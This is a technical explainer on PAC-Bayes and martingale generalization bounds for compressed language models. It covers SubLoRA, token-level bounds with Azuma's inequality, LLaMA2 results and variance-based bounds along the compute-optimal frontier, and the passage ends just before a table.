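Here $\theta_0$ is a full set of random starting weights generated from a seed fixed beforehand, so it adds nothing to the description length. These weights contain no information about language, so everything the model learns has to come from $w$.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, was originally a method for fine-tuning pretrained models. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a product of two thin matrices, so that $W = W_0 + AB$. A 768-by-768 matrix in GPT-2 small has 589,824 entries. If $A$ has one column and $B$ has one row, the update has rank 1 and only 1,536 trainable parameters. Lotfi and colleagues tried ranks 1 and 4.

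They applied these updates to the query and value matrices in each attention layer and to the final layer, which turns the network's output into token probabilities. The feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights in each transformer block, kept their random values. With these choices, the low-rank matrices have about 88,000 entries at rank 1 and 350,000 at rank 4, ignoring biases.

That is still a lot for a 10-kilobyte file, and a rank can't be lower than 1. Lotfi and colleagues therefore train a shorter vector w with d entries instead of training the low-rank entries directly. They multiply w by a fixed random matrix P, which spreads each entry of w over all the low-rank entries. Training moves the model only within a d-dimensional subspace, and d can be any number. The 2022 paper *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* had used such subspaces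 for image classifiers, following earlier experiments that looked for the smallest random subspace in which a network can still fit its training data.

A full matrix P would be bigger than the model, with nearly 9 billion entries for 350,000 low-rank entries and d = 25,000. P is instead the Kronecker product of two small random matrices, a large matrix formed by multiplying every entry of one with every entry of the other. The two small matrices need under 200,000 entries in total, and they also come from a fixed seed.

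After training w, Lotfi and colleagues quantize it and then train further. Rounding is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it to update the weights. The usual remedy, which the 2022 paper describes, is the straight-through estimator, which rounds when computing the loss but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient.

Arithmetic coding then turns the list of levels into a file. If H is the entropy of the level frequencies in bits, and L is the number of levels, the 2022 paper gives the size as at most

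$$\lceil dH \rceil + L\,(16 + \lceil \log_2 d \rceil) + 2 \text{ bits.}$$

The middle part covers each level's 16-bit value and its frequency. With d = 25,000, L = 17 and H = 3, the total is 75,529 bits (9.4 kilobytes), of which the levels and their frequencies take only 527 bits.

The last choice is d. A larger d allows a lower training loss but makes the file longer. Lotfi and colleagues trained models with six values of d and kept the one with the best bound. The table shows the effect of d on the complexity term, assuming 3 bits per entry, 17 levels and α = 0.1.

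| Entries in w | File size | Complexity term (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.9 KB | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 KB | 0.68 |
| 25,000 | 9.4 KB | 1.07 |
| 50,000 | 18.8 KB | 1.52 |
| 100,000 | 37.6 KB | 2.14 |
| 200,000 | 75.1 KB | 3.03 |

Going from 25,000 entries to 100,000 improves the bound only if it lowers the training loss by more than 1.07 bits per token.

Variants of this method are still in use. In July 2026, ddkang's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* combined a low-rank update, a random projection and quantization to obtain generalization bounds for a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning.

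### Results for GPT-2 small

Lotfi and colleagues compared SubLoRA with each of its two ingredients alone. "LoRA only" trains all the low-rank entries directly, and "subspace only" applies a random projection without the low-rank matrices. The "original model" was trained normally, then quantized and encoded with arithmetic coding. All bounds hold with 95 percent confidence. The log-loss bounds changed slightly between the workshop and conference versions, and the top-k columns come from the workshop version.

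| Method | Log loss, conference version (bits per token) | Log loss, workshop version (bits per token) | Top-1 error | Top-10 error | Top-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 12.09 | 96.17% | 78.18% | 58.72% |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 12.90 | 100% | 85.85% | 65.19% |
| Subspace only | 14.59 | 14.68 | 97.40% | 80.15% | 76.11% |
| Original model | 70.76 | 65.37 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
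| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.80% |

SubLoRA has the best bound in every column. When each ingredient is used alone, LoRA's bounds are lower than the subspace's for log loss and top-100 error but higher for top-1 and top-10 error.

The original model's bound is so high because its file is large. Storing each of the 124 million weights in 3.3 bits would give a complexity term of about 66 bits per token, even with the strongest smoothing in the search.

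In the conference version, the bound on SubLoRA's top-1 error is 96.41 percent, so the model's top guess is right for at least 3.59 percent of tokens. This guarantee is weak, because "the" makes up around one in twenty words of English text, and a program that always guessed it might do about as well. The top-100 bound is more informative. It guarantees that the next token is among the model's top 100 guesses at least 41 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for random guessing.

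Validation losses, measured on held-out text, show where the 12.12 bits come from.

| Model | Validation loss (bits per token) | Bound (bits per token) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 10.53 | 12.12 | 1.59 |
| Original model | 4.35 | 70.76 | 66.41 |

The bound is fairly tight for the SubLoRA model. If the model's training and validation losses are about equal, with α = 0.1 and n = 10,000, subsampling accounts for 0.23 of the 1.59 bits. The remaining 1.36 bits would correspond to a file of about 15 kilobytes, which is consistent with the workshop paper's charts, where compressed models take roughly 5 to 20 kilobytes.

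The bound is 7.77 bits above the loss of the original model. Restricted training raises the model's loss by about 6.2 bits, and the theorem adds the other 1.6, so a sharper inequality could remove at most about a fifth of the difference. A larger improvement requires a model that predicts better at the same file size, or a sample large enough to allow a larger file.

### Larger models

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. A model with seven times as many weights has the same complexity term if w has the same number of entries and compresses equally well, since the extra random weights add nothing to the file. A larger random network therefore gives a better bound if it reaches a lower training loss with the same number of bits.

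The 2022 paper lists as a limitation that its bounds for image classifiers gave stronger guarantees for smaller models, although larger models tend to generalize better in practice. It suggests that a nonlinear form of compression might change this. SubLoRA is nonlinear because it multiplies two matrices that both depend on w.

For the workshop paper, Lotfi and colleagues trained eight GPT-2 models of different sizes on the same data. The smallest had 4 layers and an embedding width of 32, and the largest was GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and a width of 768. The bounds on log loss improved with model size, and at a given training error the larger models compressed to smaller files. They write that it isn't clear how larger models become more compressible.

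The trend did not hold for every measure. According to a chart caption in the same paper, the bounds on classification error "consistently favor smaller models", while a third measure, the number of bits needed to store the training set with the model's help, favors much larger models than either bound does.

That last result arises because a model's file size adds much less to the storage total than to the generalization bound. The compressed training set takes about 100 billion bits, and a 10-kilobyte model adds 80,000 bits to that, or about 0.00001 bits per token. The same file adds 1.1 bits per token to the generalization bound, because the bound divides by the number of documents and takes a square root. The storage total therefore depends almost entirely on the training loss.

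The conference version extends the non-vacuous bounds to models with up to 849 million parameters. Lotfi and colleagues conclude in the abstract that larger models have better bounds and are more compressible. However, they did not search for good settings equally thoroughly at every size, so part of the difference between two models may come from tuning. This doesn't affect the finding that the bounds are non-vacuous at 849 million parameters, since a more thorough search could only have lowered them.

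### What the compressed models write

Lotfi and colleagues also generated text with the models. A GPT-2 model with normal training wrote fluent but rambling paragraphs about a sports team. The SubLoRA model produced strings such as "The UK I The, are on the the under". They describe its output as ungrammatical and say it overuses common tokens. This fits its validation loss of 10.53 bits, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among nearly 1,500 tokens at every step, compared with about 20 for the normally trained model.

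The bound therefore proves that a very poor language model generalizes. Lotfi and colleagues list this among their limitations and say that SubLoRA is no substitute for normal pretraining. They also note that the loss on each chunk is a sum over tokens, and that a proof using this structure might greatly increase the effective sample size.

Within months, some of the same researchers traced the poor text to the small number of documents (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*). With so few data points, a non-vacuous bound requires extreme compression, which ruins the model. If each of the 9 billion tokens could count as a data point, the complexity term for the same file and loss range would be about 34 times smaller.

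## Tokens as dependent data points: bounds for models in use

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent data points, so it doesn't apply to tokens, which depend on the text before them. Lotfi and colleagues used Azuma's inequality, which allows this kind of dependence, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters without changing their training. The tradeoff is that the theorem no longer bounds the loss on new documents.

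### Martingale differences

Suppose a gambler bets on a fair coin and chooses each stake, up to one dollar, after seeing the earlier tosses. She might bet a dollar after every loss and ten cents after every win. Her winnings on successive tosses then depend on one another, but her expected winnings on the next toss are zero whatever has happened so far. Any sequence with this property is a martingale difference sequence, and its running total is a martingale.

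Azuma's inequality limits how far such a total can drift. After 10,000 tosses, the probability that the gambler is ahead by 245 dollars or more is at most 5 percent, whatever betting system she uses. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same figure for a fixed stake of one dollar.

A model's losses on a text don't average zero, but we can subtract from each one its expected value given the earlier text. For a model h that doesn't depend on the text, define

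$$Z_i = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p_h(X_i \mid x_{<i}) \,\big|\, x_{<i}\big] - \big(-\log_2 p_h(x_i \mid x_{<i})\big),$$

where $X_i$ is a fresh draw of the next token from the source. Suppose a sentence continues with "tea" or "coffee" equally often, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The losses are 1 and 3 bits, and the expected loss is 2 bits. $Z_i$ is therefore +1 for "tea" and −1 for "coffee", with an average of zero. The word that occurs may change everything that follows, but each later difference still has an average of zero given the text before it.

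### The token-level theorem

Prediction smoothing keeps each loss within an interval of width $\Delta_i$, so $Z_i$ also lies in an interval of that width. A lemma by Hoeffding then limits its exponential average: for any λ > 0,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda Z_i} \mid x_{<i}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2 \Delta_i^2/8}.$$

With independent data points, the average of a product is the product of the averages. Here we can work backwards instead. Hold the first m − 1 tokens fixed, replace the average of the last factor with its limit, then do the same for the token before it, and so on. If $\hat\Delta^2$ is the average of the $\Delta_i^2$, the result is

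$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \sum_i Z_i}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2 m \hat\Delta^2/8}.$$

Markov's inequality, with the best choice of λ (which is $4t/\hat\Delta^2$), turns this into Azuma's inequality:

$$P\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m Z_i \ge t\Big) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2mt^2}{\hat\Delta^2}\right).$$

The rest of the proof is the same as for the countable hypothesis bound, with a share δP(h) of the failure probability for each hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h,

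$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p_h(X_i \mid x_{<i}) \,\big|\, x_{<i}\big] \;\le\; -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \log_2 p_h(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log 1/P(h) + \log 1/\delta}{2m}}.$$

The right-hand side has the familiar form, except that m is now the number of tokens. The theorem holds for any loss with a finite range, including top-k error.

PAC-Bayes bounds for martingales are older than this theorem. Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales*, extended the theory from independent data to martingales, with reinforcement learning as one intended use. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, derived many such results from one general theorem. For a loss with range Δ and a λ > 0 fixed in advance, one of them limits the average of the left-hand side over any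 posterior Q by

$$\hat R(Q) + \frac{\lambda\Delta^2}{8} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log 1/\delta}{\lambda m}.$$

If Q is a point mass and λ has its best value, this bound equals the token-level bound. It also holds for all values of m at once, so a researcher may look at the results before deciding when to stop collecting data. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that these earlier results could be applied to tokens and describe their own contribution as making such bounds practical for language models.

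### Which loss the theorem bounds

Chugg and colleagues call the quantity on the left the conditional risk. It is the average, over every token in the training text, of the model's expected loss when that token is redrawn from the source and everything before it is left unchanged. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) describes it the same way. If a training document has "she drank a cup of" followed by "tea", the conditional risk includes the model's expected loss on whatever word the source might have put there instead. At the next position, the context still contains "tea".

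The population risk also averages over new contexts, and the theorem doesn't limit the loss on those. Lotfi and colleagues say so explicitly.

The theorem still rules out one kind of overfitting. Suppose eight continuations of a context are equally likely and the model has memorized the one in the training text. It makes no error on the sample but would be wrong seven times out of eight if the token were redrawn. If the earlier text determines the next token, however, a redraw always gives the same token, so the conditional risk at that position equals the training loss.

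The order of documents matters for the same reason. Lotfi and colleagues assume that documents are independent draws, join them with a marker token, and prevent the model from using anything before the latest marker, so each token's context is the earlier part of its own document. If one document were instead certain to be a copy of an earlier one, the earlier text would already determine each of its tokens. The inequality would still hold, but the copied tokens would increase m without testing the model. Chugg and colleagues similarly warn that their own results, which make no explicit assumptions about the data, may be meaningless for badly behaved data.

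An artificial model shows how large the difference between the two risks can be. It combines GPT-2 small, stored at 3 bits per weight, with a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that recognizes members of a list but wrongly accepts about 1 percent of non-members. At 10 bits per document, the filter can recognize the first 20 tokens of all 8 million OpenWebText documents. After a document's first 20 tokens, the model predicts normally if the filter recognizes them and guesses uniformly if it doesn't.

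The filter adds about 10 megabytes to the file, which raises the token-level complexity term for an error rate from 0.120 to 0.132. The conditional risk doesn't change, because redrawing one token never changes its context. But the model would guess at random on 99 percent of new documents. The document-level bound would reveal this problem, because the filter alone, at 10 bits per document, makes that bound's complexity term about 1.9.

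No one expects ordinary training to produce such a model. The example shows only that this theorem can't rule it out, so concluding that a model generalizes from training contexts to new ones requires other evidence.

### Entropy and downstream scores

Lotfi and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the conditional risk is still a useful measure. To see how often a context leaves more than one plausible next token, they first took contexts from Amber, a public training dataset. They then computed the entropy of the next-token probabilities from LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model from Meta. The entropy was high for many tokens, especially at the start of a sentence. It fell as the context grew, but the average at the 768th token was as high as at the 128th.

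High entropy means that a model can't get a low conditional risk just by repeating the training tokens. (The entropy is that of LLaMA2-7B's predictions, which may differ from the entropy of the real source.) High entropy doesn't show that the model will predict well in new contexts, since the model in the Bloom filter example would also have a low conditional risk on high-entropy text.

The second kind of evidence is a comparison with performance on other datasets. Lotfi and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B to redraw next tokens in Amber contexts and measured the losses of four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on those tokens. The losses correlated 97.9 percent with the models' average accuracy on downstream tasks and 99.1 percent with their average perplexity, another measure of prediction loss.

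These correlations are across four models from one family that improves steadily with size. The logarithm of the parameter count alone has a correlation of about 97 percent with both averages, calculated from the downstream scores that Lotfi and colleagues list. The result is therefore little evidence of what the conditional risk adds to knowing a model's size. It also concerns the left-hand side of the theorem, not the computed bound.

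The conference version reports that the bound itself has a correlation of 98.9 percent with downstream perplexity and 99.4 percent with downstream error. Lotfi and colleagues computed these bounds for GPT-2 small, medium and large trained with SubLoRA. With only three data points, unrelated quantities would show a correlation of at least 98.9 percent, positive or negative, about one time in ten. For ordinary GPT-2 models, the published bounds get worse with size while downstream performance improves.

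### Smoothing that depends on the context

Document-level bounds used one smoothing strength α for every token. Lotfi and colleagues let α depend on the context by adding a small linear layer that computes it from the network's internal state. They train this layer after the rest of the model, on a subset of the training data, to minimize an upper limit on the bound.

This allows a small α where the model is likely to be right and a larger α, with a narrower range $\Delta_i$, where the model is uncertain. In the paper's experiments, this gave tighter bounds than the best single α.

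The change leaves a small gap in the proof, because Azuma's inequality, in the form above, requires ranges fixed before the text is drawn, and the ranges now depend on the text. The best λ is therefore unknown in advance. One repair is to choose λ from a list of, say, 1,000 values fixed beforehand and record the choice in the file, which adds only 10 bits.

### Why less compression now works better

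For a log loss with α = 0.1, keeping the complexity term to 1 bit limits the compressed model file to about 8 kilobytes if the data points are OpenWebText's 8 million documents, and to about 9 megabytes if they are its 9 billion tokens. With tokens as data points, SubLoRA's extreme compression reduces the complexity term only slightly, and it still worsens the model's predictions.

Lotfi and colleagues therefore tried ways to train GPT-2 small with fewer parameters but without the random subspace. They also extended LoRA to the feed-forward layers, which the earlier work had left at their random values.

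The alternatives to LoRA build each weight matrix from smaller pieces. A Kronecker product can build a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix from two 32-by-32 matrices, which have 2,048 entries in total. A Monarch matrix is the product of two block-diagonal matrices with a fixed reordering between them. To build a matrix of the same size, each block-diagonal matrix could have 32 blocks of 32 by 32. The blocks would have 65,536 entries in total, a sixteenth as many as the full matrix. A LoRA update of rank 32 has just as many entries, but a Monarch matrix can have full rank.

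The last method in the table starts from OpenAI's published GPT-2 small and only quantizes its weights.

| Method | Log loss (bits per token) | Top-1 error | Top-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA, as in the document-level work | 10.49 | 90.44% | 49.77% |
| SubLoRA on all linear layers | 10.44 | 89.38% | 49.84% |
| Kronecker with a random subspace | 10.02 | 88.75% | 47.14% |
| Kronecker | 8.03 | 80.80% | 30.14% |
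| LoRA on all linear layers | 7.85 | 78.15% | 31.64% |
| Monarch | 7.65 | 75.87% | 28.34% |
| Published GPT-2 small, quantized | 7.61 | 74.82% | 26.98% |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 99.99% | 99.80% |

The new theorem lowers SubLoRA's bound from 12.12 to 10.49 bits, close to the earlier SubLoRA model's loss on held-out text (10.53 bits). Nearly all of the remaining bound comes from the model's poor predictions. The other methods improve the bound by predicting better, and ordinary training followed by quantization does best.

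The quantized GPT-2 also generates fluent text. Its sample in the paper reads like a news report about omega-3 fatty acids and brain function, though it credits a "Duke Center for Bioethomics" that appears to be invented.

A separate experiment suggests that quantization can shrink a model file without ruining the predictions because patterns need less precise weights than memorized details do. Lotfi and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 small on 984 integer sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions and another on random integers. As they reduced the number of quantization levels, accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on the structured ones.

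### Larger GPT-2 models have worse bounds

Lotfi and colleagues also quantized the next two larger GPT-2 models. The bound on log loss worsened with size, from 7.61 bits for 124 million parameters to 8.50 for 355 million and 10.47 for 774 million. In their earlier document-level work, larger models had better bounds.

The difference comes from the compression method. A SubLoRA file doesn't have to grow with the network, but quantization stores every weight, so its file grows in proportion to the parameter count. At 3 bits per weight and α = 0.1, the complexity terms for the three models would be about 2.2, 3.8 and 5.6 bits per token. The larger models' better predictions don't make up for this increase.

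### Comparison with Markov chains

For comparison with the 7.6-bit bound, Lotfi and colleagues computed token-level bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token from how often each token followed the last k tokens in the training text. A chain with k = 0 uses only token frequencies. They also trained versions of GPT-2 small that used only the last k tokens as context.

| Tokens of context | Quantized GPT-2 small (bits per token) | Markov chain (bits per token) |
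|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | not computed |

The best Markov bound is 10.5 bits, so simple statistics of neighboring tokens, at least as these chains record them, can't explain GPT-2's 7.6.

However, the chains with longer contexts are weak baselines. Lotfi and colleagues trained them on only a million tokens, which they say was enough for performance to converge. They also smoothed them with a uniform distribution, whereas standard practice is to fall back on shorter contexts when a sequence hasn't occurred before.

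The chains' files are also larger than necessary. A decoder could rebuild any of these chains from the million training tokens, which take about 16 million bits and give a complexity term of less than half a bit. With α = 0.1, no token can have a loss above 18.9 bits, so the bound for four tokens of context could have been below 20 bits instead of 22.4. A better design might also give a bound below 10.5 bits.

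GPT-2's bound in the table improves by only 0.3 bits when the context grows from 4 tokens to 1,024, so the last few tokens account for most of what the bound guarantees. Lotfi and colleagues nevertheless take the table as evidence that transformers capture long-range correlations.

### Antibody models

The theorem fits best where people care about the training contexts themselves. Lotfi and colleagues propose antibody design as an example. An antibody is a protein, and a model can treat its amino acid sequence as text. Biologists often start from a known antibody and change amino acids at particular positions, so the starting sequence could come from the training data.

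They trained three models on about 908,000 families of related human antibody sequences, with a vocabulary of 29 tokens, and quantized them afterwards.

| Parameters | Log loss bound (bits per token) | Top-1 error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 94 million | 1.62 | 19.40% |
| 212 million | 2.06 | 26.25% |
| 377 million | 2.41 | 31.60% |
| Uniform guessing | 4.86 | 96.56% |

The smallest model again has the best bound, although the three models' validation losses are nearly equal. The theorem covers only redrawing one amino acid after an unchanged beginning. A mutated sequence is usually a new context, so the theorem doesn't cover the model's predictions for the positions after the mutation.

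### LLaMA2 on 1.2 trillion tokens

The largest models in the study come from Meta's LLaMA families. Lotfi and colleagues did no training themselves but downloaded versions that other researchers had quantized to 2, 3 or 4 bits per weight. They compressed the files with gzip and measured the loss on 10,000 of the roughly 1.2 trillion tokens in the Amber dataset. Uniform guessing over LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give a loss of 14.97 bits per token.

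At 2 bits per weight, the bounds for LLaMA2 in their main results are 4.28 bits per token for the 7-billion-parameter model, 4.51 for 13 billion and 6.39 for 70 billion. The last figure seems to be a mistake, because the error rates beside it match those of the 70-billion chat version in the full results, where the plain model has a bound of 6.14.

The 70-billion model predicts text better than the 7-billion one, so its worse bound must come from the complexity term. For an error rate, which has a range of 1, the terms at exactly 2 bits per weight are

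$$\sqrt{\frac{14\times10^9 \times \log 2}{2 \times 1.2\times10^{12}}} \approx 0.064 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{140\times10^9 \times \log 2}{2 \times 1.2\times10^{12}}} \approx 0.20.$$

Measuring the error on only 10,000 tokens adds another 0.012. Subtracting both from the published bounds gives an estimate of each model's top-1 error on the sample. (The real files are probably somewhat larger than this, which would make the estimates slightly too high.)

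| LLaMA2 model | File at 2 bits per weight | Complexity term | Published bound on top-1 error | Estimated error on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.75 GB | 6.4 points | 47.6% | 40.0% |
| 13 billion | 3.25 GB | 8.7 points | 47.9% | 38.0% |
| 70 billion | 17.5 GB | 20.1 points | 56.2% | 34.9% |

The largest model's error rate is about 5 points lower than the smallest model's, but its complexity term is nearly 14 points higher. At these error rates, the two models' bounds would be equal with a dataset of about 9 trillion tokens.

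Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 2 also raises the log-loss bound, from 4.28 to 4.49 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.14 to 7.33 for the 70-billion-parameter one. At 2 bits per weight, the chat versions, which Meta fine-tuned for dialogue, have bounds about 0.25 bits higher than the plain models. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that this tuning hurts generalization on next-token prediction. But the plain and chat versions have about the same number of bits, so the higher bounds more likely mean that chat models predict ordinary web text less well, on both training and new data.

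### If the models never saw Amber

Lotfi and colleagues say they don't know what data Meta used to train the LLaMA models, but they argue that the bounds are still valid because the theorem doesn't require the model to have trained on the text used to compute the bound. This is correct as long as the file format doesn't depend on Amber, because the union bound covers every model that the format can describe.

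If LLaMA2 were independent of Amber, however, each model would count as fixed in advance. The complexity term would disappear, leaving only the 1.2 points added for the small number of test tokens. The bounds on top-1 error would be about 41 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model, 39 percent for the 13-billion and 36 percent for the 70-billion, so the largest model would have the best bound. The 10,000 tokens would be an ordinary test set, and the guarantee would extend to new contexts from the same source.

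Complete independence is unlikely, because Amber includes a large collection of web pages and RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the training data Meta described for the first LLaMA models. If Meta trained on most of Amber, the bound needs the complexity term. The bound for the 7-billion-parameter model then means that the model's accuracy on the sample must come mainly from patterns that would also appear in a new sample, since a file with about 0.012 bits per token of text can't have memorized much of that text.

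If Meta's training data only partly overlaps with Amber, the published bounds still include a complexity penalty for the whole model, as if it had been fitted to every token of Amber. Part of the 6.4 or 20.1 points then reflects missing information about the training data rather than how the models generalize. Someone who knew which documents Meta had used could remove them from Amber and compute a test-set bound on the rest.

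## Loss variance and model scale: bounds along the compute-optimal frontier

In the LLaMA2 results, larger models had worse bounds partly because Lotfi and colleagues used the same 1.2 trillion tokens to compute the bound for every model. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so the number of model bits per training token need not grow with model size. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, ICLR 2025) analyzes how this affects the bound. It also replaces Azuma's inequality with one that accounts for how much the losses vary.

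Their figures are in nats. Uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats.

### Why compute-optimal training fixes the ratio

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. A fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text, and some combination in between gives the lowest loss. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs and concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Their own model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is exactly this ratio, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

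The bound depends on the compressed size through the complexity per token, which we can write as C (without the brackets of the compressed size C(h)):

$$C = \frac{C(h)\log 2 + \log(|K|/\delta)}{D}.$$

K is a list of 1,000 numbers that the proof below uses, and its contribution to C is negligible. If each parameter takes b bits, C is close to $b \log 2 \cdot N/D$. At 20 tokens per parameter, C is about 0.104 for 3 bits and 0.139 for 4 bits, whether the model has 100 million parameters or 100 billion.

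*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) refitted the formula with three ways of counting the models' parameters and got a ratio of about 20 each time. The ratio fell by only 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, though the uncertainty was wide.

Two 2026 papers disagree about another collection of training runs, Farseer. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that the best model size grows as the square root of compute, so the best number of tokens per parameter stays constant. *Skaling* (2026) finds that this number falls as compute grows. Extrapolated to $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, its formula gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 380. If *Skaling* is right, C rises along the compute-optimal frontier at a fixed number of bits per parameter, and the bounds could eventually get worse with scale.

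Many models in use are not compute-optimal. Developers often train a small model for much longer because small models are cheaper to run. LLaMA-3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, which makes C almost a hundred times smaller than at 20 tokens per parameter.

### Replacing the loss range with the variance

Azuma's inequality adds $\Delta\sqrt{C/2}$ to the empirical risk. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the loss range $\Delta$ is 13 nats, though most losses differ by much less.

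David Freedman proved a sharper inequality for martingales in 1975. Up to constants, its bound is the standard deviation of the losses times $\sqrt C$, plus their full range times C. When C is 0.01, the range term is a tenth of what it would be if the range were multiplied by $\sqrt C$. But the inequality requires the variance of each loss around its conditional mean, the expected loss given the earlier text. That mean depends on the unknown source of the text.

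Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues replace the conditional mean with a number that anyone can compute from the model. Let $r_k$ be the loss on token k, $\mu_k$ its unknown conditional mean, and $y_k$ any stand-in for $\mu_k$ that depends only on the model and the earlier text. Suppose the loss never exceeds the stand-in by more than Δ. (This Δ is a one-sided limit and not quite the loss range of the earlier bounds.) Then

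$$A_k = \frac{y_k - r_k}{\Delta}$$

is never below −1.

The inequality has a short proof. Take a number s between 0 and 1, so that $1 + sA_k$ is always positive. Its average given the earlier text is $1 + s(y_k-\mu_k)/\Delta$, which is at most $e^{s(y_k-\mu_k)/\Delta}$. Working backwards one token at a time, as in the proof of Azuma's inequality, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{k=1}^{D} (1+sA_k)\, e^{-s(y_k-\mu_k)/\Delta}\right] \le 1.$$

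By Markov's inequality, the product is at most 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Now take logarithms and write $\log(1+a) = a - v(a)$. The stand-in $y_k$ cancels out of the linear part, leaving

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}(\mu_k - r_k) \;\le\; \frac{\Delta}{s}\left[\frac{\log 1/\delta}{D} + \frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} v(sA_k)\right].$$

The left-hand side is the gap between the conditional risk, which the token-level theorem also bounds, and the empirical risk. Every term on the right-hand side can be measured. For small a, v(a) is close to a²/2, so the last sum is roughly a variance around the stand-in. A poor stand-in makes the bound looser but doesn't invalidate it.

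The best s depends on the data, so the researcher picks it from the list K, fixed beforehand. A union bound over the list and over all hypotheses replaces $(\log 1/\delta)/D$ with C. The result has the form

$$\Delta C + \Sigma\sqrt{C}, \qquad \Sigma = \min_{s \in K}\; \frac{\Delta}{s}\left[(1-s)\sqrt{C} + \frac{\bar v(s)}{\sqrt{C}}\right].$$

Here $\bar v(s)$ is the average of $v(sA_k)$ over the D tokens, and Σ is a single number, the loss variation.

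Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues use the entropy of the model's prediction as the stand-in. This is the average loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct. For example, if a model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. The loss is 0.11 nats if the likely word occurs and 2.30 nats if the other one does. A model that is often confidently wrong will have many losses far above the entropy, so its Σ will be large.

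The main idea behind the inequality predates the paper, although the paper calls the inequality novel. A theorem in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) also bounds an average of conditional means for dependent data. The bound holds at every sample size at once, and its width depends on the squared distance between each observation and any prediction made before seeing it. In a simulation of an event with a 1 percent chance, a Hoeffding-type interval was far too wide, while the variance-based interval was nearly as narrow as one designed for yes-or-no data. The 2025 inequality differs in its exact form, and Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues combine it with description lengths to get bounds for language models.

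### The final bound, term by term

Prediction smoothing with strength α again keeps every loss at or below log(V/α). Entropy is never negative, so we can set Δ = log(V/α), which gives ΔC = C log V + C log(1/α). Smoothing also raises the loss on a token by at most −log(1 − α). The sum of the two terms that depend on α, C log(1/α) and −log(1 − α), is smallest at α = C/(1 + C), where it is less than $\sqrt{2C}$.

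The model with a short file is the quantized one. Write $\hat R(q)$ for its empirical risk before smoothing and $\hat R(h)$ for that of the original model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the conditional risk of the smoothed, quantized model is at most

$$\hat R(h) + C\log V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \big(\hat R(q) - \hat R(h)\big).$$

| Term | Source of the cost | Value at 3 bits per parameter | Value at 4 bits | Change with scale at 20 tokens per parameter |
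|---|---|---|---|---|
| C log V | Description length times the largest losses | 1.13 nats | 1.50 nats | None |
| $\sqrt{2C}$ | Smoothing | 0.46 nats | 0.53 nats | None |
| $\Sigma\sqrt{C}$ | Variation of the losses | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Falls toward a floor |
| $\hat R(q) - \hat R(h)$ | Rounding the weights | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Falls |

Uniform guessing has a loss of log V, so the first term equals the loss from guessing at random on a fraction C of the tokens, added to the model's usual loss. At 3 bits per parameter, C is about a tenth.

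In the paper's example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 and 3 bits per parameter, the generalization gap is at most about 1.8 nats. The two terms that depend only on C and V account for 1.58 nats of this bound. Azuma's inequality at the same C gives about 3.0 nats, even with the best smoothing strength (close to 0.2). For a model with a training loss of 2.5 nats, the bound on the risk therefore falls from about 5.5 nats with Azuma's inequality to about 4.3.

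The relative advantage is larger for models trained on more text. The next table keeps 3 bits per parameter and assumes, for the new bound, that losses typically lie 2 nats from the entropy. It leaves out the quantization gap.

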